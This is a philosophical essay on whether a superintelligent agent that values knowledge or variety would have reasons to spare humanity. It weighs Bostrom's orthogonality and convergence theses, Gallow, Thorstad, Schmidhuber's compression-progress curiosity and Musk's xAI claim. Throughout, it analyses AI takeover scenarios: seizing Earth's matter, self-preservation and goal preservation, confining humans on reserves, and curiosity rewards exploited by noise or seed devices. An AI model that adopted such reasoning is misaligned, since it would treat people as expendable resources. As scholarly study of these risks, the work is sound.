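# Whether valuing knowledge and variety gives an agent reasons to spare others

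## The question and what would count as an answer

Some writers argue that an agent which values knowledge, or a varied and complex world, would have reasons not to destroy other species and societies, even if it cared nothing for their welfare. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have made such claims about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The same reasoning applies to an alien civilisation that finds Earth, and to humans in their dealings with other animals.

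Suppose an agent wants to understand the world and can take the Earth for its own use. It could break up the crust for material to build telescopes, particle detectors and computers, and use them to understand much more than it does now. People and millions of other species live on that material. Nobody is strong enough to resist the agent, and it feels no sympathy for anyone. What else could give it a reason for restraint, that is, for not destroying, harming or displacing others when it could?

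Perhaps the people and the forests are themselves worth studying. The online essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that this would matter even to a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which has no love of learning. As it spreads through space, it may meet a rival, such as an AI that wants to fill the universe with screwdrivers. The essay argues that the machine would need to know every pattern in the world to win that contest, and that human civilisation and life on Earth together are the largest known source of patterns. Destroying humanity would therefore destroy training data. The essay predicts that the machine would expand elsewhere, leave the Earth alone and watch it quietly, perhaps without humans ever learning that it had escaped. It offers the argument as speculation and asks for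 criticism. Much of the criticism it needs starts from an old distinction in philosophy.

### Wanting a thing and having a use for it

An agent's final values are the things it wants for their own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves something else the agent wants. According to Sharadin in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, almost all philosophers accept that such a reason exists only if the action promotes one of the agent's goals. In his example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella. A person has no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes or if they would rather get wet. An instrumental reason to spare humanity can likewise fail if humanity stops being useful for the agent's goal, or if the agent has a different goal to begin with.

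Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, distinguish final value from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. The distinction matters for variety because a beetle adds to the variety of the world only because other beetles differ from it. An agent could still value the beetle as an end for how it differs from everything else.

With this in hand one can pull apart three agents that the debate often treats as one.

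If an agent values variety for its own sake, existing beings are part of what it values. Killing them is a direct loss to it, much as burning a painting is a loss to someone who wants the painting to exist. The agent therefore has a reason to spare them even if they are not useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reports that it is increasingly popular to view wildernesses and animal species as valuable for their own sake. But an agent that cares about the total amount of variety, and not about the particular things that already exist, may prefer to replace a forest with a more varied designed one.

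Another agent may want knowledge for its own sake. To this agent, people are a means to knowledge, however highly it values what it learns from them. They are sources, meaning living beings, species or societies it can learn from. If it had a complete record of them, or a simulation that answered every question it would have asked them, it would lose its reason to keep them alive.

The paperclip maximiser values neither knowledge nor variety for its own sake. It needs some knowledge to make paperclips, and humans matter to it only as a means to that knowledge. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that such a single-minded agent could be intelligent at all. That objection comes up again below, but for now this section assumes that it could. Decision theorists measure the value of a piece of information as the difference between what the agent can expect from choosing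 optimally with it and without it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that this value is never negative in the idealised model, and is zero for information that will never change a decision. Much of what there is to know about human beings might well never change a decision about paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may be indifferent to having knowledge of its own, and that one for which learning takes time, effort or storage may prefer to know less.

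The screwdriver argument is weakest here. Its author holds that the machine should keep humanity because it may still find a useful pattern there, however small the chance. But an agent that weighs gains against losses would not accept unlimited losses for an arbitrarily small chance of gain.

### Orthogonality and convergence

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, framed most of the later debate about which of these agents to expect with two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows for some constraints. A very simple mind may be unable to hold very complex goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't require morality to be subjective.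 Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

Bostrom lists scientific curiosity first among the values that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence will share. The argument for restraint therefore cannot start from the observation that clever people tend to be curious. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that values variety or knowledge, and he grants that deliberate effort might produce one, but he thinks it is probably easier to build one that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi.

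Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for so wide a range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. Acquiring information falls under improving one's reasoning. The complexity essay relies on this point, since if nearly every agent wants to learn, nearly all of them have some use for sources of information.

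But the other items on the list come with it. Bostrom notes that human beings are physical resources and may be threats. The essay puts self-preservation first and preserving complexity second, but gives no argument for ranking complexity above acquiring matter and energy.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) exposes a further gap in arguments for the opposite conclusion. He separates three claims that writers tend to conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with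 it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

The argument for restraint has the same gap. The claim that knowledge helps with almost any goal is a form of Goal Realization, and it does not follow that an agent would pursue knowledge if that meant giving up a planet. Sharadin argues that neither of the leading accounts of what it is to "promote" a goal supports the claim that seizing extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Anyone who claims that preserving humanity promotes almost any goal also needs an account of promotion.

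Hopeful versions of convergence are much older than Bostrom's. On one common reading, which Sharadin reports, Kant argued that people have reason to want a world in which they help one another, because they will sometimes need help whatever their goals are. The argument is about physically and cognitively limited agents, so it is much weaker for an agent that can do everything for itself.

Bostrom's thesis also bears on whether an agent that loves variety would continue to love it. On his account, the agent has a reason to prevent its later self from losing that value. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, since accepted by *Philosophical Studies*. If they are right, rationality alone does not guarantee that an agent will keep a value that protects others today.

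### How common a taste for variety would be

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009, *In Praise of Boredom*) rejects the idea that nearly every agent ends up wanting novelty itself. Every agent that learns must choose between exploring, to find better methods, and exploiting the best method found so far. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent can make this choice without ever getting bored, because human boredom is only one way of exploring and not the most efficient. Evolution may have given people a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but people now want novelty for its own sake.

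He expects a paperclip maximiser to behave differently. Early on, it has a real interest in learning and puts a lot of effort into finding better ways to harvest resources and make paperclips. As the search yields less, it loses that interest, thinks less and produces more, repeating the best known method without finding it dull.

More broadly, Yudkowsky thinks most possible agents would not value novelty or variety at all. When someone later asked him whether an unaligned AI might at least do something humans would find amusing or cool, he answered with a flat no. *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* reproduces the exchange and describes initial puzzlement at his confidence.

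"Most possible agents" means little without a way of counting them. Arbital's *Random utility function* proposes letting computer programs specify what agents want, then drawing a program at random by a simple rule based on its complexity. Its thesis is that the best attainable world for such an agent would almost certainly be the moral equivalent of paperclips. The entry cautions that this is not the distribution of agents that actually exist anywhere. Evolution and engineers do not pick programs at random. In the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* one participant rated the probability that an evolved alien species would share the human appetite for a steady trickle of novelty as medium, and the probability for a paperclip maximiser as low. These are guesses, but they show how much depends on where the agent comes from. Another participant objected that any talk of a "vast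 majority" should give more weight to the kinds of agent that win out in competition.

Heylighen extends the argument to current AI systems. Large language models learn from human text, and he argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. A model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would not propose human flesh as raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step. He also argues that a pure maximiser of anything would have too many consequences to evaluate, which would rule out convergence as well.

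The first part is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what is possible in principle, not what one training method tends to produce. The second part would also imply that humans cannot pursue money and power, since they cannot compute the best plan either, yet they manage it by following rough rules. Heylighen himself warns that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes.

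Thorstad offers some evidence on the same side. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act. And if AI systems do inherit human values, they presumably inherit some concern for the welfare of others. That concern would then be part of their reason to spare people, and the argument from knowledge would matter less.

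### Degrees of restraint

"Sparing" humanity could mean very different things. At the least, the agent might keep a record, such as genomes, libraries, films and perhaps a scan of every brain. For the people concerned, this would hardly be restraint, since they would all be dead. The agent might instead keep a few living specimens, as a zoo does. It might keep a population large enough to reproduce and go on changing, in a place and on terms the agent chooses. Or it might leave a free and undisturbed society in control of its own territory and future.

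A critic in the discussion of the complexity essay asked how likely it is that a flourishing society of happy humans is the very best way to arrange molecules to produce interesting surprises. The critic suggested humans in servitude, a more compliant engineered species, or a carefully designed chaotic mechanism as alternatives. The reply was that interference contaminates the data, as when developers train a language model on the output of language models. That reply is fair if the agent wants to know what humans do when left alone, but it is weak if the agent wants useful ideas from them and does not mind how it gets them.

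### An inequality for keeping the reasons apart

The considerations so far pull in different directions, and it helps to write them in one line. The inequality below is an ordering device made for this purpose, not a result from the literature. The agent spares others if

**I + C + S > R + T**

- **I** is the knowledge and variety that the others supply beyond the best substitute, where a substitute is anything that gives the agent the same without the living source, such as a record, a sample, a simulation or a newly designed being.
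- **C** is what the agent gains by cooperating with them.
- **S** is the expected penalties from third parties that sparing them avoids. A third party is an agent, known or merely possible, that is neither deciding nor at risk and may reward or punish the decision.
- **R** is the opportunity cost: what the agent gives up by not putting the same matter, energy and space to their best other use.
- **T** is the threat the others pose.

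The agent measures every term by its own final values, and it must use expectations because it knows none of the terms for certain. There is no term for the others' welfare because kindness is outside the question. Knowledge the agent gains through trade counts only once, under either I or C.

Bostrom's paper already covers most of the terms. His remark about humans as resources and threats corresponds to R and T. For S, he mentions that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and might act accordingly. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might close off options for an AI by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. This consideration belongs partly under I and partly under C.

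Every term in the inequality changes with the agent's degree of restraint, so it is not enough for the inequality to hold for a free society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gains 10 and loses 8 by leaving humanity free, and gains 6 and loses 1 by keeping a population on a reserve. Both options satisfy the inequality, but the agent will choose the reserve because its net gain is 5 rather than 2. An argument for leaving others undisturbed therefore has to show that this is better for the agent than any lesser degree of restraint, which is much harder than showing that it is better than extermination.

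The terms also change with time. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine may cooperate with humans for years because cooperation yields more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying them, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Yudkowsky's account of exploration suggests one way this could happen without provocation. As the agent learns, each discovery is worth less than the one before, so I shrinks while the planet remains as useful as ever. An agent that values variety for its own sake is less prone to this change, because a species it fully understands still differs from all the others.

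## How wanting knowledge becomes a reason to spare its sources

The positive case starts from a premise widely accepted in the debate, that an agent that understands the world better will usually get more of what it wants. *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, presents this as common ground between followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans hold that learning more may tell you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them, while Kantians expect the desires of rational beings to converge as they learn. The post adds that even Humeans agree that every rational agent wants knowledge.

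The argument then has to establish the much narrower conclusion that such an agent has a reason to spare particular living beings because it could learn from them. The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent values the knowledge.

### What a piece of knowledge is worth

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has spread to several solar systems and expects to meet a rival. It must build its defences now, and it has the resources for either guns or software checks, but not both. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will attack by force and a 40% chance that it will try to corrupt the machine's software. The table gives invented payoffs, in trillions of paperclips.

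| Defence | Rival uses force (60%) | Rival corrupts software (40%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 100 | 40 | 76 |
| Software checks | 50 | 90 | 66 |

If the machine learns nothing more, it builds guns and expects 76. If it could find out for certain what the rival will do, it would build guns in one case and software checks in the other, and expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96, so certainty is worth 20 to it.

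Suppose that by studying human wars and frauds the machine can predict the rival's method correctly four times out of five. It would follow the prediction and expect 86, so the study is worth 10. If the study is right only 55% of the time, a prediction of software attack raises the probability of such an attack from 40% to about 45%, and guns are still the better choice. The machine has learned something true about its rival, but it would build guns either way, so the knowledge is worth nothing to it.

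Both results support the rules that Bostrom cites for the standard model. The value of information is never negative because the agent can ignore what it has learned and act as it would have otherwise.

However rich and surprising human history is, it cannot be worth more than 20 to the machine in this decision, because certainty is worth only 20. The value of sparing people is smaller still, because it includes only what they would add to stored records. If the records already let the machine predict correctly 80% of the time, and living people would raise that to 85%, keeping them alive adds 2.5.

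Bostrom warns that the standard model leaves out cases where an agent values knowledge for its own sake or where other agents can see into its mind. A puzzle in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* shows why the second case matters. People who have studied an AI's program, and are never wrong about what it will do, predict whether it will later hand over one paperclip. If they predict that it will, they give it 100 paperclips in advance. They will also tell it their prediction unless it pays them 90 paperclips to keep quiet. Once the AI knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip gains it nothing, so it would refuse. The predictors would have foreseen this and given it nothing. On the orthodox view of how to plan ahead, the AI should pay the 90 to stay ignorant, which leaves it with 9 after it receives the 100 and hands over one. An agent that faces equals who can read its program may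 therefore have reason to avoid some knowledge, though this exception hardly matters when only humans are around.

A more important limit is that the rule that information never hurts covers only free information. Gallow mocks a similar rule about power. He grants that free power is always useful, but says the same is true of free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena. Nobody concludes from this that superintelligences will seek out either one.

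### From compression to preservation

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* tries to turn this general use for information into a reason to keep humanity in particular. It treats learning as compression, which means finding patterns that allow a shorter description of the data. Schmidhuber describes the history of science in the same way in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Kepler had many observations of the planets. Once he saw that the planets move roughly in ellipses around the sun, he could predict most of the observations and no longer needed to store those separately.

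According to the essay, a better compressed picture of the world gives an agent more accurate beliefs, which make it more effective at whatever it is trying to do. Becoming more intelligent is therefore useful to a superintelligence with any goal, and to do so it needs complex material in which to find new patterns.

The author then divides complexity into the simulated and the unsimulated. Simulation generates data from patterns, the reverse of finding patterns in data, much as ChatGPT produces text from a compressed version of the internet. An agent that plays chess against itself is only working out what it already knows. New patterns have to come from outside the agent, and the author points out that humanity made great progress when it turned from pure reasoning to observation.

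Outside, however, there is mostly empty space, and the author regards stars and gas planets as simple. That leaves life on Earth and human civilisation as the richest known source of knowledge. The essay compares humanity to Potosí, the great silver mine, but this fits poorly with an argument for sparing humanity, because people dig mines until they are exhausted.

The author concludes from this scarcity that the agent should preserve humanity and watch it without interfering. This conclusion holds only once the agent is safe, so humans who threatened its survival would lose the protection. The condition matters most early on, while humans can still switch the agent off.

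The essay cites as evidence that people have become more protective of nature as they have grown more powerful, that they shield the Nicobar islanders from contact, and that they sterilise Mars probes. Only the last example comes close to showing people acting only from a wish for uncontaminated knowledge. People who want to keep outsiders away from isolated islanders are usually also worried about the islanders' health and freedom. The author proposes testing the idea more directly by looking for signs of a preference for complexity in present and future AI models.

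Two steps look weak even if one accepts the compression picture. First, an agent with limited time to think can benefit from working out the consequences of what it already knows. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has all the information needed to work out the best move, but still plays badly. Practice games change their decisions, and information is valuable because it changes decisions. The agent could therefore gain a good deal without any outside source.

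The other weak step is the inference from complexity to patterns. Heylighen notes that any intelligence can learn only a limited amount from noisy data about chaotic processes. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system can predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because there are no reliable data on people's passing feelings and circumstances. Much of the complexity of human society may be unpredictable in this way, in which case it would always surprise an observer but teach it little.

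### Human origins as a clue to aliens

The essay mentions a rival superintelligence but is vague about what humans could teach anyone about it. Tim Tyler, a participant in online debates about AI risk, had earlier been more specific. A superintelligence that spreads through space may one day meet aliens, and misjudging them would be dangerous. Until then, it has little evidence about them except its own past. It knows of one planet where life arose, became intelligent, built a civilisation and produced machines. Tyler therefore expects a wide range of superintelligences to study their origins intensely, preserve their history and run simulations of it.

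He applies this even to a machine that has no human values and wants only to maximise the number of gold atoms. He does not apply it to every possible superintelligence, or even to 99% of those that people are likely to build. He also expects the machines to keep a large part of the ecosystem, and thinks the clue would take billions of years to exhaust.

Tyler's version is better than the essay's in one respect, because Tyler specifies the decision that the knowledge would change. The defence example above is a short version of his argument. A machine that knows one case of a civilisation giving rise to AI might well learn something from it about other cases. Bostrom allows that uncertainty about other superintelligences could qualify his conclusions in ways nobody yet understands.

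But a superintelligence that wants to know how it came about would mostly study the past. It needs archives, fossils, genomes and perhaps reconstructions, and what people do in the thousand years after its arrival is not part of that history. Tyler does not see this as a problem, since he counts simulated humans, and humans created for experiments, among the things such a machine might reasonably keep. His critics replied that each further study would yield less. Tyler also says that human history becomes less valuable once the machine has met advanced aliens and can study them directly.

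### Built-in curiosity

Schmidhuber and Musk instead start with an agent that someone has made curious. Its interest in humans need not serve any further goal.

In Schmidhuber's designs, one part of the system learns to predict what will happen and another part chooses actions. The system rewards the acting part for experiments that improve these predictions. He expects superintelligent successors of such systems to be scientists. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says these successors will be extremely interested in humans and in their own origins as long as they don't understand life and civilisation.

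The qualification in that last clause is his own, and he explains its consequences on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anybody does with something they have understood, and other AIs will then be their best sources of new information. He finds this reassuring and calls it "protection through lack of interest". He also expects the AIs to move away from Earth and have little to do with us, because nearly all matter and energy is elsewhere. He puts the solar energy available in the rest of the solar system at two billion times what reaches our planet.

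This amounts to two arguments, one for each period. Curiosity protects humans only during the first, and afterwards their safety depends on the AIs preferring to be elsewhere. Schmidhuber compares humans' position to that of frogs, since people are much cleverer than frogs but have no wish to exterminate them. In the same answer he concedes that humans have exterminated many species by accident, including some they never knew existed. An agent's lack of interest in a species is poor protection against such accidents, because the agent won't notice that it is killing the species.

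His other predictions make the second period look worse. He expects trillions of AIs of different types to compete in fast-changing niches. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that all attempts to make sure there are only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He expects many users to give their machines goals that partly conflict with those of humans, and physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals help a machine multiply. A machine that stops to study life, or takes trouble to avoid a planet, might do badly in that competition.

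A similar argument was prominent in Musk's public case for his company xAI. When he launched it in July 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI, one that tries to understand the universe, would favour humanity because a universe with humanity is much more interesting than one without it. He presented this as a way to make AI safe. His argument doesn't assume anything about what all intelligent agents want, since the developers would make the AI curious.

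Musk's claim compares humanity only with its absence, which is too easy a test. An inhabited Earth is probably more interesting than an empty one, but the agent would compare humanity with the most interesting thing it could do with the same planet. The blogger Scott Alexander has attacked the claim on this point. The agent might also find artificial ways of satisfying its curiosity. Musk's claim gives no reason to expect the agent's interest in humanity to last longer than Schmidhuber thinks it will.

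Another difficulty is that what an agent learns may change what it wants. The Oxford University Press post describes superintelligences that set out to understand the universe and discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Even machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set humanity aside for something they considered higher. The scenario assumes that Kant's followers are right about desires and that there is such a purpose to find, and few people would grant both. But we can't rule out in advance that some truth about the universe would be bad for humans.

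### What randomly chosen desires favour

The essay and Tyler both rely on the claim that agents with very different goals would seek knowledge. Gallow uses decision theory to test claims like this. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving each way the world could turn out a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she wants more. He draws the numbers at random, favouring no outcome over any other, and asks what she would choose if she were perfectly rational.

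In a one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one option as any other, so she is as likely to prefer destroying a species as sparing it. When there are three or more options, one with a predictable result is more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last, because the value of an uncertain option is an average of good and bad outcomes. In Gallow's illustration, the chances that she picks each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that every option in a realistic decision has some chance of being chosen, and that this chance is at least 25% when there are three options.

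He also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards options that will give her further choices. Suppose there are ten prizes, one offered each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first only if she likes it best of all ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

Gallow finds that Sia has no bias towards improving her own mind. If anything, he suspects a bias against it, because she cannot foresee what she would choose after the improvement, which leaves more to chance. This damages the essay's first step, the claim that greater intelligence is useful whatever the goal. Greater intelligence may still be useful to have, but that does not show that an agent would pursue it.

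The case is stronger for a simple wish to look before choosing. An agent that observes first can let its choice depend on what it sees, so it has more plans available than an agent that chooses without looking. Gallow doesn't draw this inference, but the bias he describes towards further choices should favour looking, other things being equal. This gives Sia a reason to examine humanity before doing anything to it, but the reason lasts only until she has looked.

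The same bias underlies Gallow's suggestion that a future without humans might leave an AI with fewer choices. He also notes that humans might threaten Sia's existence, in which case a future without them would contain more choices, and he leaves the question open. He warns that the bias favours acts that might lead to further choices, which need not be acts that keep anything safe. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with another turn each time she survives, she is likely to play. If she were studying a society, the bias could favour a dangerous experiment over leaving the society in peace, provided that its survival would allow further experiments.

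The bias towards keeping one's desires is the one that supports Musk's and Schmidhuber's arguments. In Gallow's simplest case, Sia can keep her desires and later choose either of two outcomes, or adopt new desires that will lead her to the first. That makes three possible results, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. An AI that started out curious about humans would therefore have some tendency to remain so. But its curiosity could still fade as it came to understand them, as Schmidhuber expects, even if what it wants stayed the same.

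Gallow uses randomly drawn desires because he is testing a claim about agents whose goals we do not know. He grants that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than any other particular thing, and he closes by asking for empirical work on the desires future systems are likely to have. His results therefore count against the claim that restraint follows from rationality alone, but we can infer little from them about a system trained to be curious.

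Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to the idea of convergence. He also draws goals at random, treats all outcomes alike and asks what most goals would recommend. He counts information and better thinking as forms of power, along with resources, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But in many situations, no suitable notion of power can rank an agent's options unless we know its final goals. Sparing a society looks like such a situation, because the agent gains information but gives up material. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, but it predicts that they will take that chance, which gives no reason to expect them to spare anyone in their way.

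The wish for knowledge can drive an agent to take more resources. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. When it has made them, it may use spare resources to check that it counted correctly, and go on collecting material for further tests as long as it has nothing better to do. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but even a tiny gain is enough reason to continue if the AI gives up nothing it cares about by using the material.

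### Whether real intelligence works this way

Heylighen objects that a pure maximiser would have too many consequences to evaluate. The objection rests on the frame problem, which is the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities. Any working intelligence must therefore ignore almost everything, and Heylighen argues that it knows what to ignore only because it has values, which animals acquired through evolution and language models acquired from human text.

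If he is right, the essay's claim about all superintelligences, whatever their goals, fails along with Bostrom's. A paperclip maximiser that tried to learn every pattern in the world in case one proved useful against screwdriver makers would face the same impossible search as one that tried to remove every obstacle. An agent's desire for knowledge would then depend on its history. Heylighen says that what living things learn depends on what they need to survive and flourish. This suggests that an agent with a different history might find most of human life as irrelevant as people find most of the life in a handful of soil.

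Yet he strongly supports another of the essay's premises. He argues that an intelligent system cannot broaden its understanding of the world much beyond the data it already has, however long it works on itself. It has to interact with the world, test its ideas and collect new observations. AI systems made their recent leap by taking in what billions of people had observed, tested and written down over thousands of years. They have now used most of that material, and Heylighen expects further training on it to yield less and less.

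Heylighen's account strongly supports the essay's claim that outside sources matter. But in his account people do the observing, with the help of AI, robots, satellites and microscopes, rather than serving as specimens for a silent observer. He thinks no independent AI could gather meaningful data. A machine that needed people in this way would have a reason to keep them active, educated and in communication with it, which is a better prospect for them than being watched. That reason would last only until the machine could do the work itself. Heylighen doubts that it ever will, but his calculation about chess doesn't show this, since human scientists manage without exhaustive search.

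He is generally hopeful, except about AI agents that could copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour those best at multiplying, whether or not they were useful to humans. They might then compete with people for electricity. Nothing in his account would make such agents curious about their competitors beyond what helped them win.

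## What different measures of knowledge and variety reward

Musk and Schmidhuber both rely on developers to make an AI curious. To do that, the developers must pick a quantity that a computer can calculate and train the AI to increase it. A very capable agent that pursued this quantity would look for the world where it is highest, which may not be the world the developers had in mind. An agent that wants variety raises the same problem, because "variety" can mean how many species there are, how evenly individuals are divided among them, or how much the species differ.

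### Prediction error and the noisy television

One simple measure of curiosity is how badly the agent predicted what it saw next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, start from this formula:

**reward = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)**

Here p is the probability that the agent's own model gave to what then happened, so the agent gets more reward for less expected events. This tends to lead the agent to places it hasn't explored, because it predicts badly there.

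Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Although the agents were not rewarded for points, the better version outscored an agent that acted at random in about three quarters of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the curious agents learned to hit the bricks because the pattern of those remaining becomes more complicated as others are removed. They also learned to stay alive, but only because dying returned them to an opening screen they knew well. Curiosity did not give them a reason to leave things as they were in either case.

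The researchers suspect that curiosity matched the score so often because game designers use novelty to lead players through a game. They also tested a well-known thought experiment in which curiosity no longer matches reward. They built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious ones typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, because an agent could surprise itself at any time by changing the channel. In long enough runs, some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently.

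Even a perfect model of the television would not have helped the agent predict a random channel. An agent rewarded for prediction error would therefore score highest in a world full of random events to watch. Watching people would bring it some reward because they are hard to predict. But a machine that displays random images would bring more reward and use far less matter, so the highest-scoring world need not include anything alive today.

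### Entropy and information gain

Entropy is the average surprise an agent expects from its next observation:

**H = −Σ p log₂ p**

The sum runs over everything the agent might observe. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau designed a theoretical agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. He adapted it from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world, gives more weight to simple ones, and acts to maximise a reward. Orseau's agent seeks entropy instead. This works well in a world without chance, where observations can surprise the agent only while it doesn't know which world it is in, and every surprise rules out some of the possibilities. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015),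 the agent eventually acts as well as possible in any computable world without chance.

In a world with chance events, the agent can get stuck. A fair coin supplies one bit of entropy per toss forever, and an agent that already knows the coin is fair learns nothing from it. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore studied an agent that seeks information gain, which measures how far an observation moves its beliefs:

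**information gain = Σ (new belief) × log₂ (new belief ÷ old belief)**

This sum runs over the agent's hypotheses. The agent's expected gain from an observation equals the entropy of the observation minus the entropy that would remain if the agent already knew the true hypothesis. Suppose the agent has a second coin, a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails with equal probability. The first toss of either coin has an entropy of one bit. The expected gain is zero for the fair coin, because the full bit would remain even if the agent knew everything about the coin, and one bit for the trick coin, because no entropy would remain if the agent knew which kind it had. After one toss, the agent can expect no further gain from either coin, so it has no more use for them.

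*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, puts them in a grid of squares with a source of random signals next to the starting point. The entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch the noise constantly, while the information-gain agent ignores it and explores the grid.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-gain agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This could favor restraint, because the agent might learn what burning a forest would do without burning one. But the result only concerns what the agent eventually knows, so the agent may still run harmful experiments while it learns.

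Information gain rewards an agent for settling as many open questions as possible, which gives it a reason to keep existing beings as long as they are the best available way to settle some of them. The total it can gain may be limited. For example, an agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses gains ten bits by finding the true one, and after that nobody can teach it anything it counts as knowledge. If its list of hypotheses is endless, it always has more to learn, but its later questions may have little to do with people.

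### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of what it has already seen:

**reward = bits the old compressor needs for the history − bits the improved compressor needs for the same history**

Schmidhuber's measure rewards an agent for how quickly it gets better at compressing its history, which he calls the first derivative of compressibility, or the steepness of the learning curve. An agent gets no reward for sitting in the dark, because its history is already easy to describe, or for watching white noise, because no amount of study will make the noise easier to describe. Schmidhuber compares this to choosing a song. A listener tires of a song they have just heard ten times in a row, but one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds like noise. The best choice has something new in it but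 is familiar enough for the listener to find it.

A world scores highest on this measure if it endlessly supplies data that look disorderly at first but turn out to follow a rule. Life on Earth seems to fit. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe biological systems and the weather as "an almost endless well of regularities", in which each discovery uncovers new puzzles. But their examples also include two artificial ones that a computer can produce without anyone being alive: the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape that comes from a very short formula, and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules.

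### The seed device

Yudkowsky raised a more damaging objection with Schmidhuber in the questions after a talk in 2009, and *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains it. The page accepts that science and art give an agent compression progress, and that an agent could get it by keeping humans and paying them to produce both. It then raises the question of how an agent that cared only about this progress could get the most of it with the fewest resources.

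The answer uses a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a short number, called the seed, into a long string of bits that looks random. The agent builds a device that secretly picks a seed and sends the agent, say, a million bits of output. The agent can find no pattern in them, so it has to store them all. Then the device reveals the seed, which might be 256 bits long. The agent now needs only the seed and the generator's program to reproduce the whole string, which saves nearly a million bits. It can repeat this with a new seed as often as it likes.

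On a rough comparison, people would do far worse than such devices. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain has room to record a lifetime of sensory input, about three billion seconds at 100,000 bits per second, or 300 trillion bits. Even if the agent could compress one such record to nothing, a generator producing a billion bits per second would match the saving in about three and a half days.

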